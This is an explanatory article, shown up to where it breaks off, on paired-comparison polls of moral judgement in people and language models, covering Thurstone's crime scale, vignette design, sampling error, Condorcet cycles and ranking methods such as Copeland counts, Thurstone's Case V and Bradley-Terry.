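# Paired-comparison polls of moral judgement, in people and language models, and the effects of offering only two answers

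## What a paired-comparison poll of moral judgement is

A paired-comparison poll of moral judgement is a survey that shows respondents two short descriptions of behaviour at a time and asks them to pick the morally worse one. For example, one question asks whether it is worse for a woman to deliberately swerve her car to run over a squirrel or for a teenage girl to ignore her parents' strict curfew and come home late. Psychologists have used the method on people for about a century, and researchers now put the same kind of question to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) put this question and 125 others to five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*

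One answer on its own is not worth much. The ranking comes from asking about every pair in a set. Take the squirrel and the curfew, and add two more situations from the same study: someone who cheats at cards while playing with strangers, and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. Four situations make six pairs. Suppose that 100 people answer all six questions and that their votes fall as follows (the numbers are made up):

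| Chosen as worse | against squirrel | against cards | against curfew | against bake sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running over a squirrel | – | 80 | 90 | 95 | 265 of 300 (88%) |
| Cheating at cards | 20 | – | 65 | 75 | 160 of 300 (53%) |
| Ignoring a curfew | 10 | 35 | – | 60 | 105 of 300 (35%) |
| Rival team's bake sale | 5 | 25 | 40 | – | 70 of 300 (23%) |

The last column ranks the four situations, though nobody had to put all four in order. Each percentage is a selection rate, the number of times respondents chose a situation divided by the number of times they saw it. More refined scoring methods start from the same table. The drawback of comparing pairs is that it can take many questions. A set of n situations has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so seven situations need 21 questions and nineteen need 171.

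A scenario is a description of an act or situation. A paired comparison is a question that shows two scenarios and asks which has more of some quality, here moral wrongness. The response format is the set of answers a respondent may give. The example allows only two answers, one scenario or the other, which makes it a forced choice. Most polls of this kind use paired comparisons that are also forced choices, so the two terms are easily confused, but a poll can show two scenarios and still accept "equally bad", "it depends" or "cannot say". A neutral answer is any answer that favours neither scenario.

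### Thurstone's nineteen offences

The method goes back to L. L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. He borrowed it from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical quantities, where a subject might lift two weights and report which feels heavier. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he had people compare crimes instead.

He chose nineteen offences, among them vagrancy, libel, smuggling, arson, kidnapping and homicide, and paired each with every other. He gave the 171 pairs to 266 students at the university, who underlined the more serious offence in each. Some students in the trial runs had not known all the terms, so everyone in the main study got a sheet of brief definitions. On the form, he asked students who found two offences equally serious to underline one anyway, "even if you have to make a sort of guess". No pair had more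 than five blanks.

Rape came out as the most serious offence and vagrancy as the least. All four sex offences on the list ranked above every property offence.

Thurstone wanted to measure the distances between offences as well as rank them. If 90 per cent of people think A is worse than B, but only 55 per cent think B is worse than C, it seems fair to say that A and B are further apart than B and C. He assumed that the apparent seriousness of each offence varies around an average in a bell curve, which let him convert the voting shares into distances on a scale. He then checked the scale against the votes. It implied that 83 per cent of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent had. Other pairs fitted less well, and the scale was occasionally off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

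Rape ranked first in the final list, although 56 per cent of the students underlined homicide when they compared the two directly. It came first only because it did better against the other seventeen offences. Thurstone remarked that the discrepancy might just reflect unreliable data. This is plausible, because with 266 voters, a 56 per cent majority is about the largest that chance would be likely to produce if opinion were evenly split. Still, a reader who saw only the final ranking would wrongly conclude that most students had underlined rape over homicide.

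Thurstone claimed to have measured only how serious these students judged the crimes to be, and he allowed that their judgements might be quite wrong by some objective standard. Asking which crime is "more serious" is also slightly different from asking which is "morally worse", since a student may call counterfeiting serious because the courts do. A bare word like "arson" leaves each student to imagine who burned what, and why. The one-sentence scenarios in more recent polls narrow that down a little.

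In *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, Stone (2000) repeated the study some seventy years later, giving 260 college students the same 171 pairs and the same definitions. Vagrancy again ranked last, while homicide had moved up to first. Stone found the similarity remarkable. That seems generous, because the old and new scale values had a correlation of 0.51, so either set accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Bootlegging, a live issue in the Chicago of 1927, departed most from the overall pattern.

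### Why ask for comparisons instead of ratings

A poll could instead show one scenario at a time and ask how wrong it is, say from 1 to 10, but people use such scales differently. Thurstone observed in *The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 lecture, that people "vary tremendously in their use of superlatives". He preferred to show two things and ask which was better, so that nobody had to describe how good either was.

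Suppose a stern respondent rates the squirrel 10, the card cheat 9 and the curfew 8, and a lenient one rates them 6, 3 and 1. They agree about the order, so they would give identical answers in every paired comparison. But if the stern respondent rated only the curfew and the lenient one only the squirrel, the curfew would appear worse, by 8 to 6. This can happen in practice because surveys often give each person only part of the list. The scenarios that Wasson and colleagues used came with wrongness ratings from an earlier panel in which each member saw only a subset, so that each scenario had about 30 ratings. Averaging over 30 people reduces the effect of a few stern ones but doesn't remove it. A paired comparison avoids the problem because the same person judges both scenarios at the same time.

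A paired-comparison poll ranks scenarios relative to one another but does not show whether any of them is wrong at all. The bake sale's selection rate of 23 per cent in the table above therefore does not mean that voters thought it modestly wrong. Someone who thinks the bake sale is innocent and someone who thinks it is a shabby betrayal would both vote for the squirrel. When every pair gets the same number of forced votes, the selection rates in a set average exactly 50 per cent, whether the set contains four atrocities or four kind deeds.

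In a model like Thurstone's, the chance that one scenario beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so no number of votes can show which set of scores is right. Thurstone therefore treated the zero of the scale as arbitrary in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. In the offences study he set it at vagrancy to keep the other values positive. Vagrancy is also at zero in Stone's chart for 1927, 1966 and 1999, but this doesn't mean that students in any of those years thought it harmless, or that opinion about it stayed the same. Bockenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, describes this as the one problem that all comparative methods share, because knowing that one item does better than another leaves open whether either is attractive.

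Fixing a zero takes another kind of question. In the 1952 lecture Thurstone described an experiment, then under way, on birthday presents. His subjects compared single gifts, and also said whether they would rather have gifts A and B together or gift C alone. Adding 10 to every gift's score now makes a difference, because it adds 20 to the pair and only 10 to the single gift. If the values of two gifts add up, which Thurstone thought reasonable for a handful of objects, the answers fix the zero. It is much less obvious that two wrongs add up in the same way.

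A single comparison also doesn't record how much worse the respondent thinks the chosen scenario is, so a slight preference and a strong one each count as one vote. Thurstone's distances recover some of this information from the size of the majority, but a majority measures agreement, and 95 people in 100 may choose the squirrel while all thinking it only slightly worse than the bake sale. Thurstone first developed his model for one person who judges the same pair hundreds of times and doesn't always give the same answer. He then applied it to 266 people who judged each pair once, a step he called a weak point in the argument.

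A relative result is enough for many purposes. Thurstone and his co-workers gave high-school students in small Illinois towns a list of offences in pairs, showed them a film about the life of a gambler, and gave them the list again a few days later. The students then judged gambling to be a much more serious offence than they had before. The researchers could detect this shift without knowing where zero lay on the scale, because the other offences on the list stayed roughly where they were.

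### How a language model can answer a poll

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a character or a number. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling step then draws one token from those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers, so a researcher can poll a model like a crowd, by asking the question many times and counting the answers. Wasson and colleagues replaced hundreds of repetitions with a single reading of the probabilities. They labelled their two scenarios 1 and 2, told each model to reply with only a number, and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" before any draw took place. If "1" has a probability of 0.7 and "2" has 0.3, those are the vote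 shares.

A model's probability of choosing an answer is only partly comparable to the result of a human poll. When 70 per cent of people choose an answer, some individuals disagree with others, but a probability of 0.7 comes from a single system. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating this probability as the model's preference is an assumption. They also measured it before the models could do any step-by-step reasoning, which might have led to different answers.

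The answers do carry some information, however. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* describes a survey from May 2023 that gave a range of models around 1,400 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. On clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models generally chose the common-sense action. On unclear ones, such as whether to tell a white lie, most models spread their answers over both options, although a few large commercial models had definite preferences and agreed with each other. Those models are long out of date, but their answers are roughly what we would expect if the content of the question had some influence, which is necessary for a poll to be useful.

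### What a user of the ranking has to ask

Counting votes always produces a ranked list, even when the answers behind it don't fit any order. Thurstone's trouble with rape and homicide is a mild example of how such a list can mislead. *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988) reports a group scale much like Thurstone's, based on 80 students who judged every pair of ten crimes. But most of the averaged data came from distinct subgroups of students who divided the crimes into sets with no common measure of seriousness between them. The gap between the averaged ranking and the individual answers can be wider with language models. Wasson and colleagues collected 60 complete sets of answers from five models, and only 36 sets fitted a single ranking, even on a lenient test. Yet when they averaged the sets for each model, four of the five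 models appeared to have a neat and nearly identical moral order.

A different set of answers might have changed the ranking. Thurstone's students had to underline one offence in each pair, so nobody knows how many of them thought homicide and rape equally serious and guessed. If 88 per cent had tossed a coin and the other 12 per cent had all been sure that homicide was worse, the expected result would be the same 56 to 44. Some students of that period were offered a third answer. *Moral Valuations About Men and Women*, which draws on judgements that students at the University of Texas and elsewhere gave between 1921 and 1924, reports a question on whether a practice is worse for a man to do, worse for a woman, or about equally bad for both. In the study by Wasson and colleagues, Google's Gemini sometimes gave some probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074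 per cent. The researchers had told it to reply with only a number, so this figure doesn't show how Gemini would have answered if "equally bad" had been an option.

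## Writing the scenarios and setting up the polls

### What to ask

The same person can give different answers to "Which is morally worse?", "Which would you do?" and "Whom would you save?" Suppose a boat capsizes and a father can reach either his daughter or two children he has never met. In scenario A he saves his daughter and the other two drown. In scenario B he saves the two strangers and his daughter drowns. A respondent might call A morally worse, because more children die, and still say they would do A in the father's place, since people know they don't always do what they think is right. "Whom would you save?" is only about the children, not the father's conduct, and someone could answer "my daughter" while thinking that neither choice is wrong.

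Another common wording is to ask which of two states of the world the respondent prefers. A murder is morally worse than an earthquake that kills a hundred people, since nobody did anything wrong in the earthquake, but most people would much rather hear that the murder had happened.

Wasson and colleagues told the models that each sentence contained a situation "that people might think is morally wrong (or bad)", and asked which was morally worse. The word "might" is useful because it allows for a scenario that the respondent finds innocent. "Situation" is too loose, because a respondent could be judging the act, the person or the result. A poll meant to rank acts should probably ask which act is worse.

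### One wrong at a time

The two scenarios in a pair should differ in the kind of wrong they describe and in as little else as possible. If one is three times as long as the other, the extra detail may make it more vivid, and the votes will partly reflect that.

Wasson and colleagues took their scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of 132 one-sentence descriptions that psychologists wrote and tested for this kind of research. They are named after moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. Each vignette describes a violation of one of these, or a breach of manners that nobody should find immoral, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. Each is 14 to 17 words long and begins "You see", so the respondent is always a witness to somebody else's behaviour.

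To test the vignettes, the psychologists had a panel rate each one for wrongness, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and choose from a list the main reason it was wrong. A vignette stayed in the set only if at least 60 per cent of its raters chose the intended reason and fewer than 20 per cent chose any other single reason. This standard is reasonable but not very strict. On average, 69 per cent of raters chose the intended reason for the care vignettes, so nearly a third chose another reason or saw nothing wrong.

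*'It's not just immoral!'*, a study of how people dehumanise wrongdoers, used 61 behaviours, many of them adapted from the same vignettes. The researchers accepted that one act can break several moral norms and rules of civility at once, and aimed only for clear examples of each.

A poll about intention also needs to control other features of its scenarios. Otherwise, a respondent might choose the deliberate harm only because its victim was a friend. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, a brain-stimulation experiment on moral judgement, used vignettes that all had the same three parts: the context, what the agent believed and did, and what happened. The agent and victim always had the same gender, equally common names and no stated relationship. The harm was always a physical injury caused by something the agent did, not by a failure to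 act, and the agent never gained by it.

A set of vignettes that works in one country may need changes in another. In one of the loyalty vignettes, the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a study with Polish respondents, replaced him with the Polish ambassador in Germany. The act is still disloyal, but Poland and Germany have a different history from the US and Britain, so the American wrongness rating may no longer apply. Marques, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *Translation and validation of the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFVs)*, adapted the set for Brazil and tested it again there, which is safer than translating it and keeping the old ratings.

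### Matching severity

Suppose that a poll is supposed to show whether people care more about physical harm or about loyalty. If the scenario for harm is a murder and the scenario for loyalty is a tactless joke, the murder will win, and the result will say very little about the two principles. Wasson and colleagues tried to deal with this by sorting their vignettes into six blocks of decreasing severity, each with one violation of each of seven principles. (They split care into physical and emotional care.) They compared vignettes only within a block. But the matching was rough, as the ratings for physical care and loyalty show:

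| Block | Physical care | Rating | Loyalty | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setting traps to kill stray cats | 3.6 | Ambassador mocking Americans abroad | 2.8 |
| 2 | Throwing rocks at cows | 3.3 | Ex-general refusing to buy American products | 2.5 |
| 3 | Throwing a cat across the room | 3.2 | Employee joking with competitors about his firm's bad year | 2.0 |
| 4 | Running over a squirrel | 3.2 | Bake sale for a rival team | 1.9 |
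| 5 | Whipping a pony | 2.9 | Coach celebrating with the winning opponents | 1.8 |
| 6 | Hitting a student's hand with a ruler | 2.7 | Mayor calling a neighbouring town better | 1.6 |

The panel rated the physical-care violation as more severe in every block, by 0.8 to 1.3 points. So when most of the models put physical care first and loyalty last on average, they may have given more weight to physical care as a principle, or they may have picked whichever act was worse by ordinary standards, whatever principle it broke. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings can't separate these explanations. This problem doesn't affect their tests of whether the answers fit any order at all, because those tests don't depend on what the scenarios are about.

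Five of the six physical-care scenarios also involve animals, so even with equal ratings, the comparison would mostly have been between cruelty to animals and disloyalty.

Pairing scenarios across blocks would help. The panel rated the ruler scenario 2.7 and the ambassador scenario 2.8, so it found them about equally wrong. But similar people should then split roughly evenly when they compare the two, and we would learn little about that population from the poll that we didn't already know from the ratings. Matching on wrongness is more useful for finding out how another group, or a language model, differs from the panel. To learn which principle matters more to the panel itself, a designer would need to match the scenarios on something else, such as the amount of damage done, but it isn't clear how to compare the damage from bruising a hand with the damage from insulting a country.

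Matching severity also conflicts with describing only one wrong in each scenario. The psychologists who wrote the vignettes kept obvious harm out of the loyalty scenarios so that nobody would condemn the acts for the harm. As a result, loyalty violations had the lowest average rating of any foundation, 2.0, against 2.8 for sanctity. A soldier who sells his unit's position to the enemy is seriously disloyal, but he also gets people killed, so a vote against him could be a response to the disloyalty or the deaths.

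### What respondents read into a scenario

Scenarios can also differ in what they lead a respondent to assume, which became a point of dispute over *Utility Engineering* (2025), a paper on the preferences of language models. The researchers described two outcomes at a time and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", accepting only "A" or "B". In one experiment, each outcome was that a certain number of people from a particular country were saved from terminal illness. The researchers used the answers to fit a curve for each country, showing how much the model appeared to value saving a given number of people there. Comparing the curves gave exchange rates between lives in different countries. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about ten American lives came out equal to one Japanese life, and the researchers described this inequality between countries as a morally concerning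 bias.

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic who had rerun some of the experiments argued that the question measured something else. The question was about news, and news that someone in a country has recovered from an illness also implies that someone there was ill. For example, a Nigerian's recovery from malaria is plainly good news, because malaria is common in Nigeria and the recovery is the surprising part. An American's recovery is more ambiguous, because the surprising part is that an American had malaria, and there may be an outbreak. Someone who valued the two lives equally could still prefer the news from Nigeria.

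Before giving this example, the critic had rewritten the question so that each option stated who was saved and who died. In the critic's run with the original wording, GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth 6.2 American ones. The new wording reduced this figure to 1.7, and reduced the ratio between atheist and Christian lives from 5.9 to 1.4.

In two replies, the paper's first author said that the question was meant to be about news, judged against an assumed normal state of the world, and that "valuing lives from country X above country Y" fairly described the result. He said the malaria example didn't apply, because people everywhere die of terminal illness. The researchers had also tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", in case the model was reacting to differences in healthcare, and the exchange rates had changed little. He thought this version already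 made clear that only one group would be saved. The critic asked why, in that case, saying so explicitly had reduced the gaps so much, and the two did not reach agreement.

The critic seems to be right about the size of the exchange rates. If a rate drops from 6.2 to 1.7 when the question becomes more explicit, it's hard to treat either number as the value the model places on a life. But the rewording didn't remove the whole effect, because Nigerian lives still ranked above Japanese lives and Japanese lives above American ones. The rewording also didn't directly test beliefs about conditions in each country, since it added deaths to both options. A better test might describe two patients in the same hospital with the same illness and prognosis, and vary only their nationality.

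Human respondents fill in missing details too. One person who reads that a man forbids his wife to wear clothes he hasn't approved may imagine years of intimidation, while another imagines a single argument about a dress. Asking a few people to explain their answers before running a poll is a useful way to find out what they are assuming.

### How many pairs, and who answers them

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of scenarios, so seven scenarios make 21 pairs but 50 make 1,225. At ten seconds a question, one person could answer 21 in under four minutes, but 1,225 would take about three hours and 24 minutes.

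*Utility Engineering* used 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs. The researchers asked about only some of these pairs, choosing each new one for how much it was likely to add to what they already knew. This saves a lot of work, but two outcomes may never be compared directly with each other, and their relative ranking then depends entirely on how each did against others. The critic found cases where the fitted values ranked $600,000 above $800,000, which is more likely to be noise than a real preference.

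With people, the usual way to cover a long list is to divide the pairs among many respondents. An online poll that posts one pair a day does this in an extreme form, because each pair gets its own set of voters. The drawback is that the results can then go round in a circle without anyone having contradicted themselves. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in the eighteenth century. Take three voters, each with a perfectly consistent order:

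| Voter | Worst | Middle | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Squirrel | Cards | Curfew |
| Ben | Cards | Curfew | Squirrel |
| Cleo | Curfew | Squirrel | Cards |

Ann and Cleo think running over the squirrel is worse than cheating at cards. Ann and Ben think cheating at cards is worse than ignoring the curfew. Ben and Cleo think ignoring the curfew is worse than running over the squirrel. Each of these views wins its poll by two votes to one. Together the results form a cycle, which means that no ranking of the three scenarios can agree with all of them.

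Milder disagreement is enough to produce a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which 60 per cent choose x over y, 60 per cent choose y over z, and only 40 per cent choose x over z. A group can vote this way even if each person ranks the three options consistently.

If Ann, Ben and Cleo each answer all three questions, a researcher can see that none of them is inconsistent. If a different group answers each question, the researcher sees only the three majorities. The cycle could then come from Condorcet's problem, from people whose own judgements are circular, or from chance differences between the groups, and the researcher can't tell which from the votes alone.

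People who are asked every question get tired, and they may remember earlier answers and try to be consistent with them, which makes their judgements look more orderly than they are. A compromise is to give each respondent a few randomly chosen scenarios and ask about every pair among them. With seven scenarios out of 50, each person answers 21 questions, and the researcher can still look for cycles within one person's answers.

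### How many votes, and whose

If a share p of a large population would choose one scenario, the share in a random sample of n people has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 votes and a nearly even split, this is 5 percentage points. A 55 to 45 result is therefore one standard error from a tie, and chance produces a gap at least that large fairly often. By the usual convention, a result is distinguishable from an even split if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent. A 55 to 45 result needs about 384 votes to meet that threshold (1.96² × 0.25/0.05²).

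Even 384 votes is a low target when planning a poll. If the true split is 55 to 45, about half of all samples of that size will show a smaller lead and miss the threshold. A poll needs roughly 780 votes to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that split.

These numbers are per pair, so the total rises quickly as scenarios are added. At 384 votes a pair, seven scenarios need 8,064 votes and 50 scenarios need 470,400. If each person answers 21 questions, the longer list takes 22,400 people. Even if opinion were evenly split on all 1,225 pairs, about 61 would pass the threshold by chance. But a ranking doesn't need a clear winner in every pair. With 100 votes a pair, each of the 50 scenarios appears in 4,900 votes, which is enough to estimate its selection rate fairly precisely. The larger samples matter more for claims about particular pairs, such as a claim that three of them form a cycle.

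All of this assumes a random sample, which most online polls don't have. Their voters are people who happened to see the poll and wanted to answer it. Suppose a population is evenly split over whether hurting an animal is worse than betraying a friend, but those who think hurting an animal is worse are twice as likely to vote. The poll will come out at about 67 to 33. With 10,000 votes the standard error is about half a point, but the result is wrong by 17 points, and collecting more votes in the same way won't reduce that error.

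The psychologists who tested the Moral Foundations Vignettes also recruited online, but from a paid panel with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives. All the panel members were between 18 and 40, so the wrongness ratings may not hold for older people. In a second study, 94 of 510 respondents (18 per cent) failed an attention check. If that share of voters choose at random, a true split of 80 to 20 shows up as about 75 to 25. Other careless voters always pick the first option, so a poll should show each pair in both orders, to different people.

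A self-selected audience is a particular problem when each pair is a separate post. If an animal-welfare group shares the poll about the squirrel and the cards but nobody shares the one about the cards and the curfew, the two results come from different populations. Putting all the questions behind one link lets the same people judge every pair, though it doesn't make them representative.

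## Turning the votes into a ranking

In this invented example, a poll asks which of two acts is morally worse. It covers four scenarios and gets 100 votes on each of the six pairs, all from different people.

| Chosen as worse | against S | against Q | against R | against P | Total | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: stealing from a charity tin | – | 65 | 70 | 90 | 225 of 300 | 75% |
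| Q: quitting a shared flat without paying the last month's rent | 35 | – | 55 | 80 | 170 of 300 | 56.7% |
| R: reading a sister's diary | 30 | 45 | – | 75 | 150 of 300 | 50% |
| P: pushing into a queue | 10 | 20 | 25 | – | 55 of 300 | 18.3% |

The simplest ranking orders the scenarios by selection rate, which gives S, Q, R, P. A scenario's selection rate is the chance that one of these voters will choose it over a rival picked at random from the other three. For S, that chance is 75 per cent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) calls the average of a scenario's winning percentages its Borda count, after an old voting method. The Borda count equals the selection rate when every pair has the same number of votes.

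The rates then average 50 per cent, so they always add up to half the number of scenarios (here 2, or 200 per cent), and one can rise only if another falls. Suppose we run the poll again after a scandal about a stolen diary, and ten more voters choose R in each of its three pairs. R rises to 60 per cent, and S, Q and P each fall by 3.3 points, even though nobody now thinks stealing from charity is less wrong.

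### How the rest of the set affects the order

Now add a fifth scenario, T, in which someone tells a friend's secret at a party. T loses to R by 70 to 30 and beats Q by 60 to 40. R now has 220 votes out of 400, or 55 per cent, and Q has 210, or 52.5 per cent. The two have changed places, although no vote between them has changed and 55 voters in 100 still think Q is worse than R. (T's results against S and P don't affect either rate.)

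This reversal depends on R doing much better than Q against T, with 70 votes to Q's 40. Among the original four scenarios, Q did better than R against both of the others, with 35 votes to 30 against S and 80 to 75 against P. If Q also did at least as well as R against any scenario we added, no addition could put R ahead, except by chance. Statisticians say that strong stochastic transitivity holds when a higher-ranked scenario always does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every third scenario. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that ranking by average chance of winning then agrees with the underlying order. T breaks this condition. It also creates a cycle, in which majorities choose Q over R, R over T and T over Q. Researchers should test for cycles before relying on any ranking.

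Real answers can also violate the condition. Chawla and colleagues had seven language models make forced choices on four topics, including whom a runaway car should sacrifice. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than random noise around a single order would produce.

Anyone who publishes a ranking should therefore list the whole set of scenarios. A reader who only wants to know whether people think Q is worse than R should look at the direct vote between them, since the selection rates measure how each does against this particular set.

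### Counting majorities

Copeland's method ignores the size of each majority. A scenario's score is the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it:

C(i) = (number of j with p(i,j) > ½) − (number of j with p(i,j) < ½)

Here p(i,j) is the share of voters who choose i over j. S scores +3, Q +1, R −1 and P −3, which gives the same order as before. When T is added to the set, Q and R each beat two rivals and lose to two, so they tie at 0.

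Sources use the name differently. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses it for the majority count, as we do here, while Shah and Wainwright use it for the total number of votes won. In our example, that total gives the same order as the selection rates.

Copeland's method doesn't assume that scenarios lie on a scale, or that a 90 to 10 result means more than a 51 to 49 one. As a result, a few votes can make a large difference to the ranking. If six of the voters who chose Q over R had chosen R, R would have won that pair by 51 to 49 and taken second place, with a score of +1 to Q's −1. Q would still have had a higher selection rate, at 54.7 per cent to R's 52.

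The method would probably have put homicide first in Thurstone's 1927 poll, because homicide won the direct vote against rape and both presumably beat most or all of the other seventeen offences.

### Thurstone's Case V

Neither method so far measures how far apart two scenarios are. Thurstone's bell-curve model does, if we accept some assumptions. Thurstone set out five versions of it, or "cases", which differ in how much they simplify. Case V, the simplest, gives every scenario's bell curve the same spread and treats the variations in apparent seriousness as independent. The chance that i beats j is then

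p(i,j) = Φ(s(i) − s(j))

where s(i) and s(j) are the scores of the two scenarios and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. The unit of the scale is the standard deviation of the difference between two scenarios. Reading the formula backwards turns a percentage into a distance, known as a normal score. A 50 per cent share has a normal score of 0, a 55 per cent share 0.13 and a 90 per cent share 1.28.

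To get a scenario's own score, we average its normal scores against every member of the set, counting its comparison with itself as 0. For S this is (0.39 + 0.52 + 1.28 + 0)/4 = 0.55. Each normal score estimates s(i) − s(j), so averaging over all j gives s(i) minus the set's mean score. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can put it at that mean. The other scores are 0.15 for Q, 0.01 for R and −0.70 for P.

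We can check these scores against the votes. S and P are 1.25 apart, which implies that 89 per cent of voters should choose S over P, and 90 per cent did. For the other five pairs, the implied share is also within about one percentage point of the actual vote.

A published scale may use another unit. In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) set one unit as the distance that corresponds to a 75 per cent majority. Converting to their unit multiplies every score here by about 1.48 and changes nothing else.

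Equal spread is a strong assumption for moral questions, because people may agree closely about forgery and disagree sharply about abortion. Thurstone admitted that it was "not theoretically satisfactory" but found the calculation unmanageable without it. After building his scale of offences, he estimated a separate spread for each one. His accurate prediction for seduction against forgery used those separate spreads. With equal spreads, the same two scores (2.273 and 1.562) imply a majority of 76 per cent, when the actual figure was 82.

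Case V can also disagree with the selection rates, because a gain of the same size adds more to the normal score when the vote is already lopsided. Going from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.25 to the score, while going from 85 to 95 adds 0.61. Suppose R had beaten P by 97 to 3 and lost to S by 75 to 25, with everything else unchanged. R's selection rate would be 55.7 per cent, just below Q's 56.7. But its Case V score would be 0.27, well above Q's 0.15, almost entirely because of its near-unanimous win over P.

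A unanimous vote is worse because its normal score is infinite. Leaving such pairs out discards information about scenarios that are far apart. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk instead recommend maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that would make the observed votes most probable and accounts for how many votes each pair received. In their simulations, maximum likelihood alone made the distances too large, and dropping the unanimous pairs made them too small. They got closer to the true values by adding a mild assumption that very large distances are unlikely.

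### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each scenario a positive number π, its strength, and takes the chance that i beats j to be

p(i,j) = π(i)/(π(i) + π(j))

Fitting the model to the example by maximum likelihood gives strengths of about 7.8 for S, 4.0 for Q, 3.2 for R and 1 for P. Only the ratios matter, so the choice of 1 for P is arbitrary. The model implies that S beats Q 7.8/(7.8 + 4.0), or 66 per cent, of the time, and the actual share was 65 per cent.

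If we write λ = log π, the formula becomes p(i,j) = 1/(1 + e^−(λ(i) − λ(j))). This has the same form as Thurstone's model, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) that the two models usually give very similar results in practice.

The main assumption is that odds multiply. S beats Q at odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86 to 1, and Q beats P at 4 to 1. S should therefore beat P at about 7.4 to 1, or 88 per cent of the time, close to the 90 per cent in the table. Moral judgements don't have to work like this. Two acts that break the same rule may be easy to compare, so that nearly everyone agrees which is worse, even if both win about equally often against acts of another kind.

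Maximum likelihood sets the strengths so that each scenario's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For S, the model predicts about 66 votes against Q, 71 against R and 89 against P, which add up to its actual 225 before rounding. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry order is therefore always the same as the order by selection rate, and the model adds only distances between scenarios and predicted percentages.

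It also doesn't show who beat whom. Suppose 20 of S's votes against Q go to Q instead, 20 of Q's votes against R go to R, and 20 of R's votes against S go to S. S now beats Q by 55 to 45, R beats Q by 65 to 35, and S beats R by 90 to 10. R beats Q head to head, but Q still ranks above R because the totals are still 225 for S, 170 for Q and 150 for R. The selection rates and Bradley-Terry strengths are also unchanged. Hamilton and colleagues describe a proof that uses this kind of exchange to show that if total wins contain all the information in the votes about the scores, the model has to be Bradley-Terry.

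*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a looser version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of winning doesn't have to rise with every increase in the difference in score, but must never fall. Two scenarios with different fitted scores can then tie, which is reasonable when there are too few votes to separate them. The paper recommends ranking by Borda count in that case, because the fitted scores no longer reflect strength so well.

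If only a ranking is needed, selection rates are a sensible default when the design is balanced. Shah and Wainwright prove that, if every pair has the same chance of being shown, counting votes won is within a constant factor of the best any method can do at finding the top scenarios, whatever the pattern of percentages. The constants in their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 56, so the proof is more useful for showing how the number of votes needed grows with the number of scenarios than for planning a poll of four scenarios.

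### When some pairs get more votes than others

Raw selection rates can be very misleading when some pairs appear more often than others. For example, the pairs S–Q and R–P might get 400 votes each and the other four pairs 100 each, with every percentage in the table unchanged.

| | Votes won | Raw selection rate | Average of the three percentages | Bradley-Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 420 of 600 | 70% | 75% | 7.4 |
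| Q | 275 of 600 | 45.8% | 56.7% | 4.0 |
| R | 375 of 600 | 62.5% | 50% | 3.1 |
| P | 130 of 600 | 21.7% | 18.3% | 1 |

R overtakes Q by nearly 17 points because two-thirds of R's votes came from an easy comparison with queue-jumping, while two-thirds of Q's came from a hard one with theft from a charity. Averaging each scenario's three percentages with equal weight restores the original order, as does averaging the normal scores in the same way under Case V. But a percentage from three votes then counts as much as one from 400.

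Bradley-Terry accounts for the opponents and the number of votes, and it still puts Q ahead of R. It can also estimate the result for a pair with no votes. If nobody had compared Q with P, for example, it could use how each did against S and R. That estimate would depend on the assumption that odds multiply, and there would be no direct votes to check it against.

The votes also have to connect the scenarios. According to Hamilton and colleagues, this means that however we divide the scenarios into two groups, each group must contain one that has beaten a scenario in the other. If no voter had chosen P, its fitted strength would be 0 and the logarithm of that strength would be minus infinity. If half the scenarios had been compared only with each other, we could not tell from the votes how that half ranked relative to the rest.

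### How certain the ranking is

The direct vote between Q and R is too close to rank one above the other. Their selection rates use more votes, but the difference is still too small to rely on.

Q leads R by 20 votes in total, 170 to 150. With n votes on a pair and a share p for one side, the variance of the count is np(1 − p). The variance of the lead is the sum of these for Q's and R's pairs with S and P, plus four times the figure for their own pair, since each vote that moves from Q to R reduces the lead by two:

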